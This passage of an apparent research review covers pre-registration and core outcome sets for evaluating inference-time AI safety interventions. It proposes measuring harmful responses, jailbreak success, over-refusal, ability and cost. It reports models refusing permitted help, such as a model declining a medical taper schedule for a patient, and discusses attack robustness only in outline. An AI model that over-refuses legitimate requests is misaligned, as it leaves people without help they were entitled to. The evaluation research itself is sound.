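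Uptake studies count how many trials measured the core outcomes, but they don't show whether reviewers could pool the results. For instance, Kirkham, Boers and colleagues accepted a broad range of instruments for each arthritis outcome, so two trials could report the full set using different scales. A more direct test would track the share of trials that reviewers could pool before and after a core outcome set appeared, and compare it with the share in a similar disease that had no set.

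Most of this research comes from people who promote core sets. Paula Williamson, who chairs COMET's management group, is an author of the 2021 review, the funder study, the interviews and the study of major journals. The reports of low use are credible partly because they come from people who want the sets to be used. *Review finds core outcome set uptake in new studies and systematic reviews* (Williamson, Barrington and colleagues, 2022) concludes that use is low in most areas and that nobody yet knows which of the proposed remedies work.

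## Pre-registration and consensus standards tried in AI evaluation

AI researchers have begun to borrow pre-registration and consensus standards from medicine. Since 2020 they have proposed several ways to register an evaluation before running it, and in 2026 expert panels and government institutes published agreed guidance on how to evaluate AI. Most of the visible users of pre-registration are the people who propose it. The guidance mainly covers how to plan, run and report a test, and leaves evaluators to decide which outcomes to measure.

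### From conference workshops to PREP-Eval

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted an idea and a plan for testing it, and reviewers accepted or rejected the proposal before anyone had run the experiments. The successful authors then ran them and could publish the results even if the idea had failed. This goes further than a registry entry, which doesn't stop reviewers from rejecting a paper for a disappointing result. The main conference did not adopt the format.

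In 2023, Hofman and colleagues proposed a short registration template for predictive modelling. One of their concerns was accidental reuse of test data. If a team checks several versions of a model against the same test set and keeps the best one, the test is no longer independent. Hofman and colleagues tried the template in a qualitative study with machine learning researchers. Such a study can show whether people find the template usable, but not whether it reduces false claims.

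Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, describe a fuller procedure for AI evaluations of any kind. They point out that the reports developers publish with new models say very little about why they include certain benchmarks, or whether the developer ran others and left them out. Their protocol has six phases:

1. Set the goals, including what would count as success.
2. Choose the evaluation methods and specify the analysis.
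3. Write a project plan and submit everything so far to a time-stamped repository.
4. Run pilot tests, then collect the data.
5. Explore the data, then carry out the planned analysis.
6. Draw conclusions and complete the registration with a final report that explains any departures from the plan.

The registered plan is not binding. Pilot tests come after registration, and the protocol summary in *PREP-Eval v1.0* lets evaluators adjust the analysis once they have explored the data. A team could therefore register attack success as its main measure, see the results, and switch to a more flattering measure, as long as it explained the change. This requirement to explain changes matches the standard the COMPare project applied to medical journals, where authors often failed to disclose them.

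Carro and colleagues cite medicine and psychology as evidence that registration works, but the medical evidence is more mixed, since outcome switching remains common in registered trials. They also argue that writing a plan makes a team think through its methods before it spends money on collecting data. This benefit doesn't depend on catching teams that deviate from their plans, and it should help small teams with little evaluation experience, the protocol's main intended users.

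The PREP-Eval protocol comes with six worked examples. In one, evaluators search for prompts that make the 2020 language model GPT-3 produce false statements at a high rate. In another, they choose between two face recognition systems. The examples show how to fill in the protocol, but they are not evidence that other teams have adopted it. *AI Evaluation Digest*, a monthly newsletter, recommended the protocol in February 2026, but two of the newsletter's contributors co-wrote it.

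PREP-Eval does not list which outcomes to measure, so two teams could both follow it when testing the same safety filter and still produce results that cannot be compared.

### A template for experiments on AI agents

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers should preregister experiments that treat language models like human participants, for example by having them play economic games or respond to moral dilemmas. In these experiments, researchers choose the model, prompt wording, output randomness, number of retries and how to count refusals. Each run takes seconds and costs very little.

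Vaccaro considers the combination of low cost and many open choices unusually risky. Experiments with people also leave many choices open, but recruiting participants is too expensive for researchers to try every variation. Ordinary benchmark tests are cheap to repeat, but their questions and metrics are fixed. Tests of safety interventions are more like Vaccaro's experiments, because they are cheap and researchers often choose the requests, the judge, the cutoff for harm and the number of attempts themselves.

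Vaccaro showed how much such choices matter by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Varying the model, the system prompt, the question, the distance and delivery of the anchor, and the treatment of outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as evidence of a general effect. The simulation shows how much researchers could select their results, but not how often they do so or whether registration would stop them.

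Vaccaro's registration template asks for:

- the exact version of each model, its settings and the full text of every prompt
- the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result
- the version and prompt of any language model that acts as a judge, and what to do when judges disagree
- the treatment of refusals and malformed answers
- the number of prompts and models the researchers tried during development
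- a statement that data collection has not begun

Researchers who plan to check whether a result holds across several models or prompts have to list them all in advance and report the result for each. A study that registers three models and reports all three is stronger evidence than one that tests six and reports only the three where the result held.

Many of the template's items would have answered questions that papers on inference-time safety leave open. With a preregistration, readers of *ReasoningGuard* could have seen whether the team decided before or after seeing the results to report average harm scores for three of its models. The template leaves the choice of primary outcome to the researchers, so it would not have made the team's results comparable with those of other teams.

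A pre-registered judge can still be inaccurate. Afrasyab chose a judge in advance for a study of a medical safety prompt, and the judge raised many false alarms.

### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

A time stamp proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but not that the team had yet to run the experiment. Investigators in a clinical trial can't know the result before they treat the patients, but a team with access to a language model could run the whole test in an afternoon, register the plan that evening, and run the test again the next day.

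Suppose a team tries 20 wordings of a safety prompt on the same 200 harmful requests. Every wording has a true harmful response rate of 10%, and the measured rates vary independently by chance. The best wording will score about 6% on average. If the team registers that wording and repeats the test on the same model and requests, with no randomness in the output, it will get the same figure, and the registration would make a lucky result look confirmed.

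*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their procedure on current models and register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released after registration, so they cannot tune their prompts on that model before registering.

One concern is p-hacking, which means varying an analysis until it gives the desired result, in research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument. For example, in a diet study where the model judges whether people ate less, a dishonest researcher whose first prompt shows no effect can reword it until it shows one.

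Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In the first, models classified each of 100 peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before language models were widely available to the public, so the team took the correct share of AI reviews to be zero. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The team ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations, which differed in their prompts, settings and whether the model received items singly or in batches of ten.

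The team called a result a hack if a configuration gave a false finding of at least three percentage points. The base rates in the table come from counting the paper's usable results.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0% written by AI | second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Counted as a hack | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Hacks among all usable results | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
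| Hacks that disappeared on the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| Hacks that carried over | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

Comparing the last row with the base rates shows how much a researcher gained by searching for a configuration that gave a false finding. With the food diaries, the gain almost disappeared on the next model, where such a configuration gave a false finding 27% of the time, compared with 24% for all configurations. With the peer reviews, such a configuration was about twice as likely as the average one to give a false finding on the next model. Some of that advantage came from a weakness that several models shared. Four of the six configurations that carried over used batches, and they carried over from a Google model to an Anthropic model and then to another Anthropic model.

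Many of the food diary hacks were probably luck. A model guessing at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a hack needed 59% to be statistically significant in a one-sided test, and only two of the 44 reached that. They chose the lower bar of 53% so that the experiment could pick up small shifts. The experiment is good evidence that a new model removes lucky findings, but weaker evidence that it removes strong biases that a researcher deliberately builds into a prompt.

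The team also followed its own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Of seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%. The paper discloses that GPT-5.4 came out too late to be among the pilot models in the registration. Using GPT-5.3 instead would have given a slightly better result, because all five hacks that had worked on it failed on Grok 4.20.

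Thomas and colleagues simulated two ways a researcher who knows about the protocol could try to beat it: registering the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model, or registering the one that had worked on the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. When they limited the eligible models to a single company, it blocked at least 50%, though some of the single-company groups were very small.

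A protocol could block every hack by never finding anything, so the team also checked whether it could detect real effects. They resampled the food diaries to create true differences of various sizes. The next model detected these differences about as often as a second test on the original model did. The two confidence intervals overlapped at every size, which is consistent with equal sensitivity but doesn't prove it.

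The diet study did not involve a safety intervention. It used the language model only as an instrument, so a result that disappears on a new model was probably false. In a safety study, researchers are also studying the model itself. If a safety prompt works on one model and fails on the next, the first result may have been luck, or the two models may respond differently. Repeating the test on the original model with new requests would help separate these explanations, much like the inspector that Komiyama and Maehara proposed for cherry-picked datasets.

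The method would suit safety prompts and external filters best, since developers can use them unchanged with a new model. A steering vector is specific to one model's activations and would not work on another model. A team could instead register the procedure for finding the vector, including the training examples and the rule for setting its strength, and then wait for the next model with public weights.

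### Objections to pre-registration

Vaccaro argues that the low cost of experiments on language models makes registration more necessary, because researchers can easily try many versions that readers never learn about. This is a reply to Horton and colleagues, who study language models as stand-ins for people in economics. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. They think registration works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions. Systematic reviews in medicine are a useful precedent for registering low-cost studies, since researchers now widely endorse registering these reviews even though analysts can redo them endlessly at almost no cost.

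Vaccaro is right about the danger, but ordinary registration only partly addresses it. Researchers can still try many versions first and register afterwards, as in the example of the 20 wordings. The template asks how many versions they tried, but this depends on an honest answer. Vaccaro acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. Waiting for a new model gives stronger protection because it doesn't depend on researchers being honest.

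Researchers have made some important discoveries about language models by noticing unexpected behaviour, and a rigid plan might discourage them from following it up. Vaccaro answers that they can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory and confirm the interesting ones in a registered study. The template also allows plans in stages, so researchers might register that they will switch to harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right in the pilot.

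This objection has little force against registering the final test of a safety method. Developers need to try many prompts, thresholds and steering strengths, and nobody suggests registering each attempt. But a paper that recommends a filter usually ends by comparing it with other methods, and the researchers could fix the outcomes, requests and judge for that comparison once they have finished development. Beyer and colleagues advise developing on a small subset and keeping the full dataset for the main claims, which fits this approach well.

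**Models change within months.** A developer may withdraw or alter a model named in a registered plan before the study runs. Vaccaro recommends recording the exact version and access date, and archiving the inputs and outputs of models available only through a company's service. Thomas and colleagues treat the rapid turnover as an advantage. During the ten months they studied, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days (median 10.3) for the next eligible model. Most academic projects could accommodate that delay. A team limited to models with public weights, or to a single company's models, might wait longer.

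An eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers. Otherwise, a team that disliked the result on one model could decide that the next model was the first to qualify. The limit on unusable answers matters in practice because two of the 20 models, both from Google, gave no usable results on the food diaries.

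Registering a single design means choosing arbitrarily among thousands of reasonable combinations of model, prompt and setting, and the result may not hold for the others. Vaccaro accepts this limitation and suggests registering a set of combinations with a rule for summarising the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. For a safety filter, a team could register three judges and commit to reporting the least favourable result. This would take more work than a single test, but it would show readers how much the conclusion depends on the judge.

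Machine learning researchers often publish their code, so anyone can rerun an experiment. Vaccaro argues that this does not replace pre-registration, because the code reproduces the version the researchers chose and doesn't show the versions they abandoned. It also leaves the search for problems to reviewers, who have little time, and to other researchers, who would have to pay for the computation.

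Although pre-registration is built around significance tests, researchers can register any kind of claim, so it can also be used in machine learning, where many papers report no such tests. For example, a team might commit to calling its filter successful only if attack success falls by at least 10 percentage points and over-refusal rises by no more than 3. A rule like that would also stop the team from ignoring whichever of the two outcomes turned out badly.

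Psychology provides some evidence that registration helps. Vaccaro cites studies in which registered experiments reported smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. Less selective reporting could explain this difference, as it could the one between heart trials before and after 2000, but researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways.

Registering studies is more routine in psychology than in AI research. OSF Registries, one of the main platforms psychologists use, holds more than 100,000 public entries. Vaccaro wants conferences to ask authors whether they registered a study and, if not, why. Funders could also make registration a condition of a grant. In medicine, trial registration became nearly universal only after leading journals refused to publish unregistered trials, which suggests that such demands matter more than the quality of the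 template.

A few developers are building tools for pre-registering AI evaluations. One project on Manifund, a site where projects seek funding, is a tamper-evident ledger for claims about AI evaluations. Its developer describes the problem as proving to outsiders that the criteria came before the results. By late August 2026, the project had got as far as a first conversation about a pilot. Such a ledger can show when a plan was recorded but, like any time stamp, it can't show whether the team had already seen the results.

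### The AI Evaluation Consensus Delphi

Evals-Consensus, also called AI Evaluation Consensus, is an initiative to find out which evaluation practices experts agree on. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes it as a pre-registered protocol that uses the Delphi method, the repeated rounds of rating that medical researchers use to develop core outcome sets. The initiative sought participants from government, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, and people could volunteer on its website.

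Such a panel can draw candidate practices from the literature. Reuel and colleagues, whose audit of published AI results found many missing settings, also reviewed 52 papers and extracted every statement that recommends, warns against or sets conditions on a way of evaluating AI. They grouped these statements into a list of proposed practices, which they describe as suitable for a later Delphi study rather than as a finished standard. One member of their team is affiliated with Evals-Consensus, so the list may well have contributed to its work.

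The initiative published its first guidance in mid-2026, after a public consultation and the Delphi study. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations and for reporting their results. Individuals and organisations from several countries signed a public statement in support.

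Experts may agree more easily on general good practice, such as documenting an evaluation, than on anything that limits their own choices. That would fit clinical trialists' reluctance to give up choosing their own outcomes.

Participants in the Delphi study judged practices rather than outcomes, so an expert could support clear documentation of every metric without having a view on whether studies of safety filters must measure over-refusal. The study shows that AI evaluators can recruit a panel, hold several rounds of rating and publish what they agree on. A group that wanted a core outcome set for inference-time safety could use the same process with a list of candidate outcomes.

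### Guidance from governments and expert groups

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes that test AI systems. In February 2026 it published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* from NIST, the US standards agency.

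The members agreed that evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. In its account of the discussions, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. The members left open which measures evaluators should prioritise and how flexible reporting templates should be. The question of which measures to prioritise is close to the one a core outcome set would answer.

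At the time, NIST was collecting public comments on NIST AI 800-2, its draft guidance for automated benchmark tests. The ledger's developer reports on Manifund that the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration. The developer has a stake in that comparison, but the comparison is consistent with the network's view that evaluators should set their objectives first. Recommending that evaluators document their criteria in advance is still much weaker than requiring them to file a public record.

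In July 2026 the network, abbreviated NAAIMES, published fuller guidance that builds on the NIST draft. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance covers tests that score each answer without direct human judgement, often by using another language model. It is intended for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) starts with defining an evaluation's objectives, then covers selecting tests to meet them, designing a protocol and running it. Evaluators therefore choose outcomes to suit their own objectives. The guidance excludes the testing of safeguards, so it doesn't directly cover most inference-time safety interventions.

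Members of the network have also published their own advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes that evaluators report at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, and the limits on interpreting the result, including statistical uncertainty. The UK AISI reports that a French institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first identify the decision the test will inform and what result would change it. They can then start with a quick test and investigate further only if it finds something.

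The French advice makes sense for a single evaluator, but it could make results less comparable. A bank that worries about fraud and a school that worries about wrongful refusals would each test what matters to its own decision. Under a core outcome set, both would also report a few outcomes that only the other needs.

STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, covers tests of whether a model could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and other organisations. Developers who follow it describe what each test measures, how they graded the answers, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how its performance compares with a baseline such as human experts. STREAM should make reports much easier to assess, but developers who follow it may still use different tests.

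The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, also from 2025, come closest to the subject of inference-time interventions. A developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, then describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence justifies confidence. Stating the requirement first resembles naming a primary outcome in advance. But each developer writes its own requirement, and the principles largely leave out drawbacks for ordinary users, such as wrongful refusals, because they focus on misuse.

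| Document | What it covers | What it standardises | Who picks the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREP-Eval | any AI evaluation | planning, registration and disclosure of changes | the evaluators |
| Vaccaro's template | experiments on AI agents | contents of a registration | the researchers |
| Evals-Consensus guidance | AI evaluations in general | practices for building, using and reporting evaluations | the evaluators |
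| STREAM | chemical and biological capability tests | contents of a developer's report | the developer |
| NIST AI 800-2 | automated benchmark tests | how to plan, run and report tests | the evaluators |
| Network guidance, July 2026 | automated tests of language models | how to set objectives, choose tests and run them | the evaluators |
| UK safeguard principles | safeguards against misuse | steps for showing that safeguards are sufficient | the developer |

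All seven present agreed or proposed ways to evaluate, but none specifies a set of outcomes that every study must report. Better methods and reporting would still make a core outcome set more useful, because readers can compare two over-refusal rates only if they know how each team measured them.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes plans for methods that would let organisations in different countries compare tests of biological capabilities. The group separates tests of a model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI on what people can do, because each supports a different conclusion. The same distinction matters for inference-time interventions, since testing a filter alone does not measure how the whole system performs.

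### Randomised trials with people

Tests of how AI affects people can use the same design as a clinical trial, and medicine's reporting rules then apply more directly. The AI Evaluation Digest describes a 500-participant randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute and a government unit on the future of work. Access to a leading model improved the quality of work on common workplace tasks by 25% on average and productivity by 61%. The gains varied widely, and there was no significant improvement on open-ended tasks such as planning.

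Medical researchers have guidelines for trials of treatments that involve AI. CONSORT-AI covers reports of completed trials, and SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols. Both were published in 2020, after a Delphi study and a consensus meeting. They require investigators to state which version of the AI system they used, how they handled its input data, and how people worked with its output. Like the general CONSORT guideline, they require a full account of the trial's outcomes but don't prescribe which outcomes to measure.

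A company could run a similar trial of a safety filter by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without it, provided the unfiltered version was safe enough to offer. The trial could measure how often ordinary users meet a wrongful refusal, and whether they then rephrase the question or give up. Benchmarks of harmless requests that sound dangerous can't show either of these. A trial would be less useful for rare and serious harms, since even a very large group of ordinary users might include almost nobody trying to cause them.

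## Which outcomes belong in a minimal set

A minimal set for inference-time safety could have five outcomes: the harmful response rate, the attack success rate, the over-refusal rate, general ability, and delay and cost. Studies that make certain claims would have to add another outcome. No panel has rated this list, so it is a proposal rather than a consensus. Existing guidance leaves the choice of outcomes to evaluators and developers, and even the UK safeguard principles largely omit wrongful refusals.

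### Four tests for including an outcome

Medical researchers already have tests for choosing measurements. *OMERACT* (Tugwell, Boers and colleagues, 2007) describes the filter that the rheumatology group applies before it endorses a measure. Its members ask whether the measure captures what it should (truth), whether it separates situations that matter, such as a patient's state before and after treatment (discrimination), and whether researchers have the time and money to use it (feasibility).

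OMERACT uses this filter to judge instruments. A group choosing outcomes for language-model safety could adapt it into four tests:

1. The outcome matters to the people the system affects.
2. An inference-time intervention can change it.
3. A small laboratory can measure it.
4. No other outcome in the set already implies it.

The second test excludes, for example, the energy used to train the model, because no filter can change it. The third is included because one outcome that is expensive to measure can reduce use of the whole set, as happened with X-rays in rheumatoid arthritis. The fourth keeps the list short.

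Some important outcomes are too expensive to measure in every study. The arthritis set therefore required X-rays only in trials that lasted at least a year. A set for language models could likewise require an expensive outcome only in studies whose claims depend on it.

### Harmful answers and their severity

The harmful response rate passes all four tests, since reducing harmful answers is the purpose of these interventions. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as harmful. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, offers a detailed public definition, with twelve hazards sorted into three groups.

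| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Contextual | sexual content, specialised advice (electoral, financial, medical, legal) |

Evaluators can switch off a contextual hazard that doesn't apply to their product. Sexual content is unacceptable in an app for children but may be a desired feature elsewhere. For crimes, weapons and self-harm, a reply generally violates the standard if it enables, encourages or endorses the act, but not if it only gives information. Raters judge the reply, not the request, and they normally accept general knowledge that a search engine would also provide. Rules like these would help two laboratories label the same reply the same way.

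AILuminate's basic score is a system's violation rate, the percentage of its replies that violate the standard. The benchmark converts this rate into one of five grades, mostly by dividing it by the rate for a reference system. The reference comes from the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. A system is "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference rate, "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, and "Poor" if it is at least three times the reference rate. "Excellent" requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less, which means at most 12 violations in the official test of 12,000 requests.

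These grades are too coarse for comparing interventions. Suppose the reference violates the standard in 2% of replies, and a filter cuts a model's rate from 2.5% to 1.2%. The filter removes more than half of the violations, but the model is graded "Good" both before and after. The reference will also change as open models improve, so the same model with the same filter could get a different grade next year. Studies should therefore report the number of violations and the number of requests.

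A single overall rate can hide a failure on one hazard, which is a reason to report the twelve hazards separately. But a test of 200 requests includes only about 17 per hazard, so a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. MLCommons has published about 1,200 of its practice requests, or roughly 100 per hazard if they are evenly spread, which would cut the margin to about 10 points. It provides the full practice set of 12,000 to those who ask.

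One reason to measure severity as well is that the harmful response rate counts a workable weapon recipe the same as a libellous sentence. Researchers could score each reply from 0 (harmless) to 3 (gravely harmful) and average the scores across all requests. If two methods each leave 10 harmful answers out of 200, both have a harmful response rate of 5%. But if all of one method's harmful answers score 1 and all of the other's score 3, their average severities are 0.05 and 0.15.

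Severity scores are much harder to agree on. Judges already disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and a scale also requires someone to decide whether one grave answer is as bad as three mild ones. Ghosh and colleagues list a graded scale as a possible improvement to AILuminate, which currently uses a yes-or-no label. Until researchers validate a general scale, a breakdown by hazard is a reasonable substitute, and severity can stay optional.

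### Wrongful refusals and withheld help

If the set measured only harmful answers, a model could do well by refusing every request. It would earn AILuminate's top grade, because a refusal never violates the standard. Adding the over-refusal rate corrects this, and the rate is easy to measure with XSTest's 250 safe requests or with OR-Bench, a larger collection.

Refusal rates measured on harmless requests that sound dangerous overstate how often ordinary users meet a refusal, which is the main weakness of this measure. Researchers could get a second rate with almost no extra work by counting refusals on the exam questions they already use to test general ability. Exam questions are not typical conversations either, but few of them sound dangerous. Studies should also report partial refusals separately.

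Over-refusal counts every wrongful refusal equally, whether the user wanted a joke or emergency advice. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, measured how much harm withheld help could do. The benchmark has 60 medical scenarios, most of them written so that the clinically useful answer conflicts with the answer a cautious model is likely to give. It scores two kinds of harm:

- **Commission harm** runs from 0 to 3 and covers dangerous things the model says.
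- **Omission harm** runs from 0 to 4 and covers necessary help the model leaves out. A complete failure to engage scores 4.

Gringras also weights scenarios by urgency, from 4 for most emergencies to 1 for cases where caution is the right response. An omission score of 2 therefore counts as 8 in most emergencies and as 2 in those cases.

In one scenario, a patient who has taken a sedative for three years has ten days of pills left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks how to reduce the dose safely. In all five graded replies, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give a schedule, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist with such a patient asked, the model gave a schedule all five times.

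Under AILuminate's rule for medical advice, a model can either refuse or give advice with a disclaimer, and raters ignore whether the advice is accurate. A safety prompt that made a model refuse instead of giving advice with a disclaimer would leave its AILuminate score unchanged.

It is debatable how bad the refusal was. Gringras wrote the reference answers alone, and no guideline endorses the ten-day schedule in this answer. The model told the psychiatrist that ten days was too short or lacked evidence. But omissions seem to cause much of the harm from medical AI. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice on clinical consultations, found that omissions accounted for most of the potential harm.

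Scoring omission harm is the larger difficulty. Gringras had Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash score the same replies. Claude followed a detailed protocol with a checklist of six to eight actions for each scenario, while Gemini used a shorter rubric. Of the 551 replies that Claude scored 1 or higher for omission harm, Gemini scored 477 (87%) as zero.

A better judge would not have solved this problem. Two physicians who used the shorter rubric agreed with Gemini at least about as well as with each other. The rubric caps the omission score at 1 if the reply offers a practical way forward, and advice to visit an emergency department usually counts as one.

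The checklist offers a more concrete measure. Gringras marked some actions in advance as likely to conflict with safety training, such as providing a dose schedule. In the scenarios that had both patient and doctor versions and a full audit, models completed 69% of these actions for patients and 82% for doctors, compared with 71% and 73% of the other actions. A judge that is generally harsher on replies to patients would not easily explain this pattern. However, the data come from only eight pairs of scenarios, and Claude graded all the replies, including its own.

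A study could define withheld help as the share of necessary actions missing from a reply, counting each partly covered action as half. A reply that covers four of seven actions fully and two partly scores 5 out of 7, so 29% of the help is missing. Each field needs an expert to write its checklist of necessary actions, which is too much to expect of a general paper on steering vectors. Withheld help should therefore be a compulsory outcome only for studies that recommend an intervention for health, legal, financial or crisis advice.

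Studies need a rule for scoring blank replies, since a filter that blocks a reply may leave the user with nothing. In IatroBench's main run, GPT-5.2 returned no text in 86 of its 600 replies, nearly always after reaching the maximum output length. Its commission harm was the lowest of the six models (0.09), but its omission harm was the second highest (1.13). Without the blanks, its omission harm would have been 0.64, the lowest of the six. Studies should count a blank reply to a harmless request as a refusal and report the number of blanks.

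### General ability

An intervention can leave refusals unchanged and still make answers worse, so general ability belongs in the set. The simplest measure is the model's exam score with the intervention minus its score on the same questions without it. A small laboratory can easily measure this.

The main problem is choosing which benchmarks to use. The self-reminder, for example, barely changed one reasoning model's MMLU score but nearly halved its MATH500 score. A minimal set should therefore require at least one test of knowledge and one that needs long reasoning. Neither test measures how well a model writes or gives advice, so studies of filters for customer service or creative writing could add a comparison of answer quality, provided they name the model they compare against.

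### Robustness

Steering can make a model much easier to jailbreak while barely changing how often it refuses plain harmful requests, so the attack success rate cannot be inferred from the harmful response rate, and both belong in the set. A small laboratory can measure the attack success rate with a published collection of attacks and a fixed number of attempts.

MLCommons combines the two in its "Resilience Gap", which measures how much a system's safety falls under attack. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack than in the ordinary safety test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that some leading models with "Good" or "Very Good" AILuminate ratings became less safe under attack.

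The gap between how often a model answers plain and disguised harmful requests is misleading on its own. A model that answers 40% of plain requests and 45% of disguised ones has a gap of 5 percentage points, while a much safer model, with rates of 2% and 20%, has a gap of 18. Studies should report both rates, from which readers can calculate the gap. They should also check the judge that scores the responses, because MLCommons warned that its evaluator's error rates in the draft version were too high for high-stakes decisions.

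A fixed collection of attacks overstates robustness because a real opponent can learn from failed attempts and adapt to the defence. Ghosh and colleagues therefore expect expert attackers to do substantially better than AILuminate's requests. Testing against such an opponent matters most to people who rely on the defence, but many laboratories lack the skill and time to do it. It should be compulsory for studies that claim a defence protects against deliberate attackers, and optional for those that claim only that it reduces harmful answers to ordinary users. There is no standard instrument, but a team could agree on a number of attempts with outside testers beforehand, then report that number with the success rate.

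### Stability of refusals

Most safety tests use only one reply to each question. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models, running each request on each model with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.

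Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of replies to a request that receive the most common label. If a model refuses 15 times out of 20, partly complies three times and fully complies twice, the index is 0.75. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, as it was for 7% to 12% of requests. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, with 89% of the 112 unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Some of the overall instability may therefore reflect uncertainty about whether a request is harmful.

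Instability matters to safety because users can try again. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time. If it always gives them to the same tenth of requests, repeating a request makes no difference. But if every request has a 10% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, a user who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one.

A stable model is not necessarily safe. A model that answers every harmful request has a perfect stability index of 1, and the most stable of Larsen's models refused the least. Judge errors can also look like instability. At a temperature of zero, at least 9 of the 81 label changes for one model came from the judge alone.

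Stability works better as part of reporting the harmful response rate than as a separate core outcome. A study could run each request five times and report both the average rate and the share of requests that got a harmful answer at least once. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single reply matched the result from many replies 98.7% of the time with no randomness and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Larsen recommends one reply per request with no randomness, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

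Stability across rewordings is a separate matter. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* started with 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests and generated five rewordings of each. For every refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They then measured how much the model's token representations, token probabilities and overall predictability differed between the refused prompt and each accepted one. The average difference is the prompt's Confusion Index, and the Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts whose index passes a threshold.

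| Model | False refusals | Average Confusion Index | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.70% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% |

The three models refused almost equally often, but their Confusion Rates differed enormously. Much of that difference depends on the threshold, because the average indexes are fairly close. The measure also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

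A simpler measure would be the share of rewording groups in which the model answers some versions and refuses others. Any laboratory could calculate it from the replies alone. It would be a good optional outcome, but someone would first have to check that every version in a group is harmless. The researchers kept only rewordings that automatic filters rated as moderately risky, so some refusals may have been justified.

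### Delay and cost

Delay and cost belong in a minimal set because users notice delay and developers decide whether they can afford a method. Including cost has a precedent in medicine. OMERACT's general areas of health outcome include "dollar cost", and Williamson and colleagues report that OMERACT's later framework strongly recommends measuring resource use. Delay and cost are also the easiest outcomes to measure, because researchers can record them while running the other tests.

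The simplest measure of delay is the time to a complete answer with the intervention divided by the time without it, on the same hardware and requests. Unlike a ratio of times per token, this includes the extra time taken when an intervention makes answers longer. Studies should also report the delay for the slowest few percent of requests, because a filter that adds ten seconds to one answer in a hundred raises the average by only 0.1 seconds. They should also report the extra computing cost per 1,000 requests, since running a second model alongside the first may be expensive even when it adds little delay.

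### The proposed set

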